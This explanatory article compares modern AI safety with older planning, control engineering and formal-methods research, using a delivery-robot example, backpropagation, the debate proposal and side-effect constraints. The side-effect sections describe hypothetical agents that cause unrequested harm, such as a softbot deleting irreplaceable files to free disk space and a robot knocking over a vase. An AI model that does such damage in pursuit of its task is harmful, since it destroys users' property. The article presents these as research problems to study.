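# How much of modern AI safety rediscovers earlier planning, control and verification research

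## What planning, control, verification and AI safety each study

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. It took shape mostly in the 2010s. By then engineers and computer scientists had spent decades keeping steam engines, aircraft, chemical plants, robots and operating systems within limits. Much of that earlier work belongs to automated planning, control engineering and formal methods. Automated planning is the study of programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Control engineering deals with devices that measure a physical system and correct it as it runs. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does.

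These older fields overlap with AI safety in subject, but how much of it they had already worked out depends largely on what each field assumes. The easiest way to see those assumptions is to give all the fields the same small problem.

### A delivery robot

A robot has to carry a parcel from a mailroom to an office. The long corridor is safe and takes five minutes. A shortcut crosses the landing at the top of a staircase. The robot takes one minute to reach the landing and another to cross it, but on one crossing in ten it slips and falls to the bottom of the stairs, which ends the trip. The robot can also turn back from the landing to the mailroom, which takes a minute.

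The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here there are four states: the robot is in the mailroom, on the landing, at the office or at the bottom of the stairs. The mathematician Richard Bellman set up such problems in general form in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), which considers a physical system with a set of "state variables" and someone who must make decisions about it at certain times. The options at each point are the *actions*, and a rule that gives an action for every state is a *policy*. The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point every minute.

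A *Markov decision process* puts these pieces together. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on nothing else, so it makes no difference how the robot got to the landing. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. If *V*(*s*) is the best expected total from state *s* onward, then

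*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ],

where *R* is the expected reward of the step itself, *P* is the probability of landing in state *s′*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Once the trip has ended, *V* is zero.

One can find the robot's best policy by working backward by hand. Crossing from the landing takes a minute and delivers the parcel nine times in ten, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. From the mailroom, the corridor is worth −5 + 10 = 5 and the shortcut is worth −1 + 8 = 7. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut, and the robot falls down the stairs on one trip in ten. The arithmetic is correct, but the reward had no term for falls, which the designer presumably cared about.

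With a fine of 30 points for falling, the value of crossing drops to 5 and the value of the whole shortcut drops to 4, so the corridor is now the better route. Any fine above 20 is enough to make the corridor better. But if the robot ends up on the landing, the best policy is still to cross, because turning back and taking the corridor is worth only 4. The robot would turn around only if the fine were above 40.

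The Markov decision process came out of operations research, the mathematics of running factories, fleets and supply chains. The name goes back at least to Bellman's *A Markovian decision process* (1957), which studies mathematics that arose from the problem of when to replace industrial equipment. Researchers in all the fields described here now use the model, though not all start from it.

### Planning

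A planner takes an initial situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a plan. The classic way to write down the actions comes from a robotics project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program that was still being built. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is in the mailroom" and "the office door is shut". Each action has *preconditions*, which must follow from those statements before the robot can act, and *effects*, which list the statements to delete and the statements to add.

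The preconditions for carrying the parcel to the office might be that the robot and the parcel are both in the mailroom and that the office door is open. The action's effects delete the two statements that put the robot and the parcel in the mailroom and add two that put them in the office. If the door is shut, the action is unavailable, so the planner looks for another action whose effects include the missing precondition, such as sending a signal that opens the door, and places it earlier in the plan. Nilsson and Fikes took this strategy of finding a difference and reducing it from an older program, the General Problem Solver. They combined it with a theorem prover that checks whether a precondition or a goal holds in a given set of statements.

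Nilsson and Fikes's most lasting decision was to assume that anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to write separate axioms for everything an action left unchanged, for example that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. The difficulty of handling all these non-changes is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes's convention deals with it and saves an enormous amount of proof, but the planner can only account for changes that somebody wrote down. If the robot's wheels leave mud on a clean carpet and mud isn't among the listed effects, the planner's model will still show the carpet as clean.

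Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971) became the basis of most later planning languages. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues wrote one of these, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that planning programs could compete on the same problems.

Classical planning assumes that actions have the effects their descriptions specify. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, explain this in terms of the transition function, which maps a state and an action to what comes next. If the function returns exactly one next state, the machine can follow a fixed list of actions without checking its state. If it returns a set of possible next states, or a probability distribution over them, the machine has to observe its current state and choose its next action accordingly. The probabilistic version is called a Markov decision process, and planning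 researchers study it too.

### Control

In a 2008 textbook, Åström and Murray define control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. A controller repeatedly senses what the system is doing, compares that with the desired behavior, and computes and applies a correction, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The control engineer starts from equations of motion, which describe how the system responds to the controller and to outside disturbances, and produces a *control law*, a formula that turns measurements into corrections.

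For the delivery robot, control deals with the movements needed to carry out an instruction such as "take the corridor". The wheels slip a little, and the robot drifts off the center line. Suppose that ten times a second it measures its distance *e* from the line and shifts back toward the line by *k* times that distance. The next error is then (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 8 centimeters shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With *k* = 2.5, the robot overshoots, and the error grows from 8 to −12 to 18 to −27, until the robot hits a wall. Any *k* between 0 and 2 brings the robot back to the line, so the engineer can work out which corrections are too strong before building anything.

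The physicist James Clerk Maxwell did this for real machines in 1868. His paper *On Governors* studied devices that hold an engine at a steady speed, for instance with spinning weights that fly outward as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. Maxwell wrote out the equations for several designs and showed that a disturbance dies away only if the roots of a certain equation all have negative real parts. This condition explained the behavior of a governor built by Fleeming Jenkin. As Jenkin turned up its power, it regulated speed more quickly, until the governor began to oscillate and the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell could give complete conditions only for equations up to the third degree, and said he hoped mathematicians would take up the rest.

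The basic guarantee in control is *stability*, which here means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors. It holds for the equations that model a machine, and for the real machine as far as the equations describe it.

Control has never been clearly separate from the decision problems above. In *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) treated feedback control as a decision process with many stages and applied the same backward reasoning used to solve the staircase problem.

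### Formal methods

Formal methods developed around computer programs. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, and the first difficulty is finding a language to write one in. Early work on program correctness dealt with programs that read an input, compute and stop, so a specification could simply relate the output to the input. This doesn't suit an operating system, which should keep running. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed specifying such programs by how they behave over time, and singled out two kinds of property. An *invariance* is something that holds throughout every run, for example that two programs are never in a critical section at once. An *eventuality* is something that must happen at some later point, for example that whenever a user requests a resource, the system eventually grants it.

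*Temporal logic* is the language for such statements. It adds operators like "always" (written **G**), "eventually" (**F**), "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Pnueli adapted it from a logic of tenses that Rescher and Urquhart had studied, as he acknowledged. It also applies beyond software. Pnueli's definition of a system requires only a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and a starting state, and he noted that it covers programs that drive robots. The delivery robot's specification is **F** office ∧ **G** ¬fallen, which means "eventually reach the office, and never fall".

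Verification research studies how to check whether a model meets a specification. For a long time, people did this by writing proofs by hand. *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982) introduced a mechanical alternative for systems with finitely many states, called *model checking*. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gave an efficient version, in which the specification is written as a temporal logic formula. The program starts with the smallest parts of the formula and labels every state where each part is true, then uses those labels to evaluate larger parts until it reaches the whole formula. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the state graph. At the time, the program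 could check systems with several hundred states in seconds, and Clarke and colleagues thought the method was useful for up to a few thousand states.

The robot has only four states, so a model checker can handle it easily. If the model allows every action available to the robot, the checker would report that "never fall" fails, and could give the path mailroom, landing, bottom of the stairs as a *counterexample*. If we delete the action that leads from the mailroom to the landing and start the robot in the mailroom, the property holds. That result is a proof about the model, so it does not cover hazards the model omits, such as a loose floor tile in the real corridor.

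*Synthesis* goes a step further and builds the program from the specification. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the problem to the logician Alonzo Church in 1957 and explains it as a game between the system, which tries to satisfy the specification, and the environment, which tries to prevent this. A winning strategy for the system is a program that meets the specification whatever the environment does. Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 with a method that always finds the answer, but its running time grew faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Temporal logic reduced this to a double exponential, which is still steep, and the first competition between synthesis tools took place only in 2014.

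In the robot's version of the game, the environment controls whether the robot slips. The winning strategy is to take the corridor from the mailroom and to turn back from the landing. The reward-maximizing policy under a 30-point penalty instead crosses from the landing. The two differ because the designer penalized falls in one case and prohibited them in the other. Some methods compromise between these approaches. Yin and colleagues describe a form of synthesis in which the system must meet its specification with at least a set probability. Setting that probability at 95 percent rules out the shortcut, which succeeds only 90 percent of the time, and nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a fall. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and caps the expected number of falls.

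### AI safety

*Reinforcement learning* is for cases where nobody supplies a model, such as the model of the building used so far. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the *agent* as the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* as everything outside it. The agent acts, observes the new situation and receives a reward, and over many trials it shifts toward actions that have brought more reward. A robot that learned this way in the real building would have to fall down the staircase to learn that it is dangerous.

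Often nobody can write down the reward either. For example, there is no obvious formula for how helpful an answer is. *Training from human feedback* replaces the formula with people's judgments. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then trains the main system to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs this way, and the method later became a standard part of building chatbots.

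AI safety can be described as a body of writing with several sources. It has no single founding technique like Maxwell's stability analysis or Pnueli's logic. One source is machine learning, where researchers had long studied how to make learned systems reliable and how to let them explore without causing damage. Another is philosophy, above all Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considered what might happen if a machine far more capable than people pursued a badly chosen goal. A good part of the field's thinking appeared first, and sometimes only, as posts on online forums such as LessWrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) added to these discussions a list of five problems about accidents in machine learning that researchers could start experimenting on.

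Most of the examples in that agenda involve a cleaning robot, similar to the delivery robot here. Researchers have since turned to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, and to agents built on them. Today's counterpart of the delivery robot might be an agent that receives the instruction "get this parcel to the office by noon", opens a browser, compares couriers and pays for one. Nobody has written out the agent's possible states, and its only specification is that one sentence of English.

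| Year | Field | Landmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1868 | Control | Maxwell derives stability conditions for engine governors |
| 1957 | Operations research | Bellman writes on the Markovian decision process |
| 1957 | Formal methods | Church poses the synthesis problem |
| 1969 | Formal methods | Büchi and Landweber solve it in principle |
| 1971 | Planning | Fikes and Nilsson publish STRIPS |
| 1977 | Formal methods | Pnueli applies temporal logic to programs |
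| 1982 | Formal methods | Clarke and Emerson publish an early form of model checking |
| 1998 | Planning | McDermott and colleagues create a common planning language |
| 2014 | AI safety | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | AI safety | Amodei and colleagues list five concrete problems |
| 2017 | AI safety | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train agents from human comparisons |

### Why the overlap is hard to judge

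Planning, control, verification and AI safety study similar problems. A robot that must not fall down the stairs is a sensible example in all four fields, and the mathematics of states and actions carries over with little change. Together with the dates above, these similarities can give the impression that AI safety arrived late and repeated what others had done.

The assumptions carry over much less well. A planner needs a list of actions with their effects, a control engineer needs equations of motion, and a model checker needs a state graph and a written specification. A modern learned system often comes with none of these. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) note in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* that much recent progress in machine learning rests on statistical methods whose decisions are hard to understand, while formal methods have advanced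 through symbolic techniques that define behavior precisely. They also think it unrealistic to expect that anyone will ever verify every part of an autonomous system. An old theorem may therefore be correct and relevant to the problem but impossible to apply, because the system lacks the description that the theorem assumes.

Differences in vocabulary also make the fields harder to compare. Reinforcement learning researchers say "policy" where control engineers say "control law" and researchers working on synthesis say "strategy". A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Yin and colleagues write *X* and *U* for states and actions, where a machine learning paper would more likely use *S* and *A*. Åström and Murray warn that even "control" has many meanings that vary between communities. Someone who searches for "policy" and "reward" can easily miss a paper on control laws and costs that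 contains the same result.

The papers also appeared in different venues, and few people read all of them. Maxwell presented his to the Royal Society, and the RAND Corporation issued Bellman's in its own series. Fikes and Nilsson presented theirs at an artificial intelligence conference, and Clarke and colleagues published theirs in a journal on programming languages. Much AI safety research came out as preprints and forum posts.

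A resemblance between an AI safety paper and an older one does not by itself show rediscovery. The newer paper's researchers may have reached a published result without knowing of it, or they may have openly borrowed the method and changed it to fit a new kind of system. They may also have solved a different problem that looks the same only because both papers use states and actions. Finding out how much of AI safety falls under each description requires comparing the older and newer papers case by case.

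## What counts as a rediscovery

Comparing cases requires a definition. Here, later work counts as a rediscovery if it passes four tests:

- Priority: the earlier result was already in print.
- Sameness: a translation carries the later problem onto the earlier one, and the earlier result's assumptions still hold.
- Independence: the later authors did not use the earlier result.
- Value: using it would have changed the later work.

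### Applying the tests

Priority is the easiest criterion to check. The earlier result must have been published, but it need not have been well known. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, observed that a century-old discovery can still be part of what is known even if nobody alive has looked at the record of it. A result in an obscure journal therefore counts, but one left in a desk drawer does not, because later researchers could not have found it.

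Showing that two results are the same takes the most work. Suppose a paper on the delivery robot's drift in the corridor reports that the robot returns to the center line for any correction strength *k* between 0 and 2. Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors doesn't contain this result, even though distance from the line corresponds to deviation from the engine's set speed, and the robot's steering corresponds to the governor. Maxwell's equations describe governors that act continuously, while the robot corrects itself ten times a second. If it steered back continuously, at a rate of *k* times its error, any positive *k* would work. The upper limit of 2 exists only because the robot waits between measurements, so the precedent to look for is later work on controllers that act at intervals.

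A paper's reference list is weak evidence of whether its authors reached a result independently. Authors may leave out an earlier paper because they never saw it or because they didn't think it worth mentioning. They may also cite a paper they barely used, perhaps because a reviewer asked for it. Their own account of how they reached the result is better evidence, where one exists.

The value test requires the earlier work to have offered something the later work lacked, such as a proof, a more general method or a warning that an approach fails. This test is the most speculative because it involves judging how the later work would have differed if it had drawn on the earlier work. Without it, every paper that independently shows that a large enough penalty deters a reward-maximizing robot would count as a rediscovery.

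Work that passes all four tests is a rediscovery. A paper that cites the earlier work but doesn't use its method is a case of citation without use. A paper that uses the method, credits its source and changes it to fit a new kind of system, often because one of the old assumptions no longer held, is an adaptation with credit. If so few assumptions hold after translation that the earlier result doesn't apply at all, the two works are alike in name only.

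| Verdict | Does the translation hold? | Did the later authors use the earlier work? | Did they name it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rediscovery | Yes | No | No |
| Citation without use | At least partly | No | Yes |
| Adaptation with credit | Partly, so they change the method | Yes | Yes |
| Likeness in name only | No | No | Either |

Authors can also use earlier work without citing it. This is a failure to give credit, but readers will find it hard to tell apart from rediscovery.

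### Merton and Swanson

The best-known account of repeated discovery comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about it in 1961 and again in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Merton used the word "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently, whether at the same time or years apart. In the 1961 paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he argued, contrary to the usual view, that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made by only one person need explaining. His evidence included Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were still unknown when he died, so other scientists made them again.

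Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had published a list of some 150 "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one person, in 1922. Merton noted that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and many others had remarked on it, mostly without developing it.

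Merton also defined rediscovery in terms of signals and noise. Someone publishes a finding, the signal gets lost among other publications, and someone else has to send it again. He therefore denied that repeats are necessarily wasteful. A finding that nobody notices has little effect on science, and each independent repeat gives it another chance to be noticed. Also, nobody knows how many people must work on a hard problem to make a solution likely, so a funder who pays for only one attempt may end up with no solution.

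If Merton was right, we should expect some rediscovery in AI safety, and a case of it doesn't show that the researchers were unusually careless. It would be more informative to compare the rate of rediscovery in AI safety with the rate in other young fields.

In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples. They counted papers as multiples if they independently displaced the same reference, using the Disruption Index, which measures how far later papers cite a work in place of the sources it built on. The results support Merton's view that discoveries arise more from historical context than from individual genius, but not his use of a Poisson distribution to model the number of repeats. That distribution describes repeats that happen independently at one average rate. If the average were one discoverer per discovery, only about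 one discovery in 270 would have five or more. Li and colleagues found a long tail, with heavily repeated discoveries more common than the Poisson model implies.

Their criterion is looser than the sameness test, though, because two papers with quite different results could displace the same predecessor. Merton's notion of a multiple is also broader than rediscovery as defined here, since it includes simultaneous discoveries and repeats of Cavendish's unpublished work, neither of which passes the priority test.

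The information scientist Don Swanson described a different way for published knowledge to go unused. In 1986 he published two papers on what he called "undiscovered public knowledge", including *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. Raynaud's syndrome is a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too readily. One group of papers described what fish oil does to the blood, and another described what is wrong with the circulation of people with Raynaud's. Swanson put the two together and suggested that fish oil might help. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes such literatures as logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive", which roughly means that they don't cite each other.

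*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* distinguishes several forms of this hidden knowledge. The fish oil case is an undrawn conclusion, where the premises are in print but nobody has combined them. Other forms include many weak pieces of evidence that add up to a strong case, and an overlooked refutation of a hypothesis that people elsewhere still believe.

Someone who draws a new conclusion from published premises has made a discovery. So has an AI safety researcher who combines an old theorem about control with a new fact about neural networks and reaches a conclusion that neither field had published. But if control engineers had already shown that a method fails, and AI safety researchers overlooked that result and proposed the method for the same problem, the case would easily pass the value test.

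### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, a method used to train neural networks, is a well-documented example on which to test the definition. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training it requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the final output. Backpropagation calculates this for all the weights in a single pass from the output back through the layers. It became popular through a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which introduces it as "a new learning procedure".

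Control engineers already had a procedure very similar to backpropagation for planning flight paths. The Chess Programming Wiki's backpropagation bibliography lists Henry Kelley's *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths* (1960) and Arthur Bryson's paper on multi-stage allocation processes (1961). These two papers are enough to pass the priority test.

Other claims to priority are harder to judge. According to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, Seppo Linnainmaa described the algorithm in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis that was never published, and Paul Werbos developed it in 1971 but didn't manage to publish it until around 1982. By the standard used here, Linnainmaa's thesis doesn't count as earlier public work.

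For sameness, a short note called *Backpropagation Formula* (2021) sets out the translation. The control problem is to choose commands *u*₀, *u*₁, … that minimize

*J* = φ(*x*ₙ) + Σ *g*(*k*, *x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), where *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*k*, *x*ₖ, *u*ₖ).

Each symbol has a counterpart in a network:

| Symbol | Flight path | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₀ | Starting position and speed | Input |
| *u*ₖ | Steering command at step *k* | Weights of a layer |
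| *f* | Equations of motion | The layer's operation |
| *x*ₖ | Position and speed after *k* steps | Signal after *k* layers |
| φ | Penalty for missing the destination | Error in the final output |
| *g* | Running cost, such as fuel | Usually zero |

Control engineers solve the problem with the *costate*, λₖ, which is the change in total cost per unit change in the state at step *k*. With no running cost, λₙ is the slope of φ at the final state, and each earlier value is computed from the next one: λₖ = λₖ₊₁ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ₖ. The slope of the cost with respect to the command *u*ₖ is then λₖ₊₁ × ∂*f*/∂*u*ₖ.

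Take a two-layer network in which each layer multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, so the signal goes from 1 to 2 to 6. Suppose the correct output is 5 and the cost is half the squared error, or 0.5. Then λ₂ = 6 − 5 = 1, and the slope for the second weight is 1 × 2 = 2. Going back one layer, λ₁ = 1 × 3 = 3, and the slope for the first weight is 3 × 1 = 3. Subtracting a tenth of each slope changes the weights to 1.7 and 2.8. The output becomes 4.76, and the cost falls to about 0.03. A machine learning researcher would call the λs backpropagated errors, but the arithmetic is the same.

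A flight path has one starting point, whereas a network has to learn from many examples using the same weights. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, handled this difference by joining all the examples into one large network with an output component for each, which gives a standard optimal control problem in discrete time. Dreyfus concluded that neural network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley-Bryson formulas, and added that the usual chain-rule derivation had appeared in control research in 1962, in Dreyfus's own work. Dreyfus therefore had a stake in who got credit, but readers can check the equivalence by working through the algebra.

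The translation wouldn't have worked for every neural network. Many early researchers used units that output either 0 or 1, because that was how real neurons were understood at the time. Such a unit's output is flat except at a jump, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the backward calculation yields nothing useful. *Backstory of backpropagation* gives this as one possible reason the first wave of researchers missed the method. Frank Rosenblatt, the best known of them, usually wired the first layer of a two-layer network at random and trained only the second. The 1986 networks used smooth units, so the equivalence holds for them.

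The evidence on independence comes mainly from Rumelhart. *Backstory of backpropagation* reports that he reinvented the method in 1982 and freely admitted not citing earlier work because it was so obscure. When he learned of that work is somewhat unclear, but the evidence doesn't suggest that he borrowed from it.

Knowing the earlier work would arguably have been useful too. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) treated backpropagation as a simplified version of the control formula. The full version has a loss term at every step, so a trainer can set targets for units in the middle of a network as well as at its output. Mizutani and colleagues did this for a small industrial problem. Researchers who knew the control literature would have had this option from the start, and might have had the basic method years earlier. It is unclear how much they could have done with it on the computers of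 the 1960s.

So the method for computing gradients passes all four tests, though the test of value is the least certain. The same isn't true of the whole 1986 paper, because it also showed that a network's middle layers can learn useful representations of their input, a result with no equivalent in research on flight paths.

### The dispute over AI safety via debate

An example from AI safety is harder to settle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. They hoped this would let people supervise answers too complicated to check directly, because an opponent would point out the flaws. This depends on their central claim that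 it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million, along with a figure for the first half of that range. Together these imply a figure for the second half, and at least one of the two halves' figures must be wrong. Bob says which, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test without having to count the primes. Irving and colleagues also prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. A judge who checks answers without a debate can reach only the class NP, which is thought to be much smaller.

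*Alignment Gaps*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an employee of the telecommunications company Ericsson, argues that alignment preprints often miss relevant academic research because that research uses different terms. Its topics come partly from a March 2024 course on AI alignment. It faults the debate paper, one of its examples, for not mentioning some two decades of research on argumentative dialogue games. In these games, software agents put forward claims from their own stores of knowledge. Formal rules determine which moves are legal, such as asserting, challenging or conceding, who may move when, and what counts as winning. The papers recommended in the post go back to 1997.

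The complaint about the references is accurate. The debate paper lists 33 works, including half a dozen studies of how people's beliefs bias their reasoning, several papers on computer Go and a radio program about debating, but none on formal argumentation. The research on formal argumentation clearly came first, and nothing in the list suggests that Irving and colleagues used it, though we can't tell from the list whether they knew of it.

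One reader of *Alignment Gaps* liked the post and hadn't known about argumentation games, but objected that it sometimes resembled asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite one on mouse psychology. The reader wrote that researchers who study people should know that research on mice exists, but needn't discuss it in every paper. Likewise, a paper on interpreting deep neural networks needn't discuss interpreting decision trees.

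The author replied that researchers don't have to cite everything generally relevant, but should do a quick search for closely related work. If they find some, they can mention it so that others can follow it up, explain why it doesn't apply, use it, or show which concrete problem it fails to solve.

The disagreement is largely about how similar the older results are to the newer work. The comparison with mice depends on the older results being about a different subject and needing a good deal of work to carry over. The author assumes they are close enough that the newer researchers have to show otherwise. The second and third options both require someone to try carrying the older results over and see whether they still hold. The first option doesn't, and researchers who stop there cite the older work without using it.

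The rules of the game translate well. Debaters correspond to dialogue agents, statements to moves, and the turn order and length limit to the protocol. *Alignment Gaps* points out that other researchers have since formalized debate in two argumentation frameworks, which would be difficult if debate and formal argumentation had little in common.

The judge matches less closely. In a dialogue game, a formal criterion determines which claims stand at the end, but in the 2018 proposal a person decides, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. Whether people can do this reliably is an empirical question, so a theorem about which claims survive under formal rules doesn't settle it. The agents differ too, since the debaters learn to argue by playing against copies of themselves and don't need an explicit store of claims.

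No one in the exchange has shown that the older work would have changed the proposal, either. *Alignment Gaps* says it won't detail how the academic research could help solve alignment problems. Some of the proposal's known weaknesses were computational. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original version required the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and worked only for systems without randomness. It fixes both problems with new protocols in the same complexity-theory framework. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also builds on complexity theory. Argumentation research might have helped with other things, such as rules against evasive answers, but that case has yet to be made.

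On this evidence, the debate proposal does not rediscover dialogue games. It shares their format, and a paragraph on them would have been useful to readers, but its main claims are about human judges and computational limits. Its PSPACE theorem is adapted, with credit, from complexity theory. The proof takes a few lines and relies on a result in Michael Sipser's textbook, which Irving and colleagues cite.

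## Side effects in planning in 1994 and in AI safety since 2016

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. If the delivery robot tracks mud across a carpet on its way to the office, it still delivers the parcel, and its objective does not account for the mud. Planning researchers published a method for preventing this kind of damage in 1994. AI safety researchers took up the problem in 2016, using similar examples and citing the 1994 paper.

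### Safe and tidy agents

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Its main example is a "softbot", a program that carries out a user's instructions on a computer. When the user tells it to bring disk use below 90 percent, it deletes irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. In another example, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on the highway.

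Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function that ranks all states of the world, but the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Requiring it to prove in a temporal logic that each action is harmless would also have taken too much computation. They chose two simpler kinds of constraint that an ordinary planner can check while it builds a plan.

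The stricter kind is *dont-disturb*. Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the plan's *j*th action. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every way θ of filling in the variables in *C*,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ,

where ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. To protect the user's files, *C* would be "*f* is on tape or *f* is a file". The variable *f* can stand for anything on the disk, so the agent may delete a file only if there is a copy on tape.

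The "if" means that the agent only has to avoid creating new violations. If a constraint protects certain files from being readable by others, and one of them is already readable, the agent can leave that one alone. The "if" also means that dont-disturb constraints never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Ordinary constraints require a condition to hold over some period, and no algorithm can always tell whether a set of them is consistent.

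The weaker kind, *restore*, applies only when the plan is finished. If *G* is the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then (*W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ).

With restore(compressed(*f*)), the agent may uncompress a file to read it but should compress it again afterward, unless the user asked for an uncompressed file.

Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal and restore below it. A softbot should therefore refuse an order to free up space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it should carry out a job even if the only way to do it leaves a file uncompressed.

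### Checking a plan

Before Weld and Etzioni's planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects *E* with each dont-disturb constraint *C* and works out the condition under which *E* would break *C*. For example, if *C* is "*P* or *Q*" and the action makes *P* false, the action breaks *C* when *Q* is false too. Unless the planner finds that a violation is impossible, it has four possible repairs:

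- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- Confront: the effect happens only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that condition is false when the agent acts.
- Evade: the planner makes sure that the other part of the constraint still holds after the action.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

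Suppose the softbot plans to free up disk space by deleting *paper.tex*. After the deletion *paper.tex* is no longer a file, which breaks the constraint if it isn't on tape. The planner can't disavow this effect, because the file exists at the start. It can't confront it either, because the delete command removes the file under all conditions. It can still refuse, or it can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, which lets the user free the space and keep the paper.

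Each check takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of the action's effects and *c* is the number of basic statements in the constraint. Deleting *paper.tex* has one relevant effect and the constraint has two statements, so the check takes almost no computation. The checks' influence on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer options, which may speed up the search, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

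For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds cleanup goals. This can fail if the planner chooses an action whose mess can't be undone, even though a different action would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni hadn't run into this problem in the cases they studied, and they thought this was because most actions are reversible. A compressed file can be uncompressed, and a few steps will clean up most messes in a kitchen. People have also made many environments easy to tidy, for instance by installing dishwashers. Where messes are easy to reverse, the extra planning grows only in proportion to the number of cleanup goals.

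All of this relies on the usual assumptions of classical planning. The agent has complete and correct knowledge of the starting situation, its actions always have the effects in their descriptions, and only the agent changes the world. As in STRIPS, each description must also list everything the action changes. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

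"The First Law of Robotics" briefly considers a world with other people in it. A constraint could cover only the agent's own actions, one user's actions, or everyone's. An agent that enforced its constraints on everyone might tidy up while somebody was still working, or undo changes that somebody wanted. The paper predicts that users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

### The vase and the passive baseline

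*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, so it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but may not think of other harms, such as a shorted electrical socket or damaged walls. Amodei and colleagues wanted the robot to avoid these too, without anyone having to list them.

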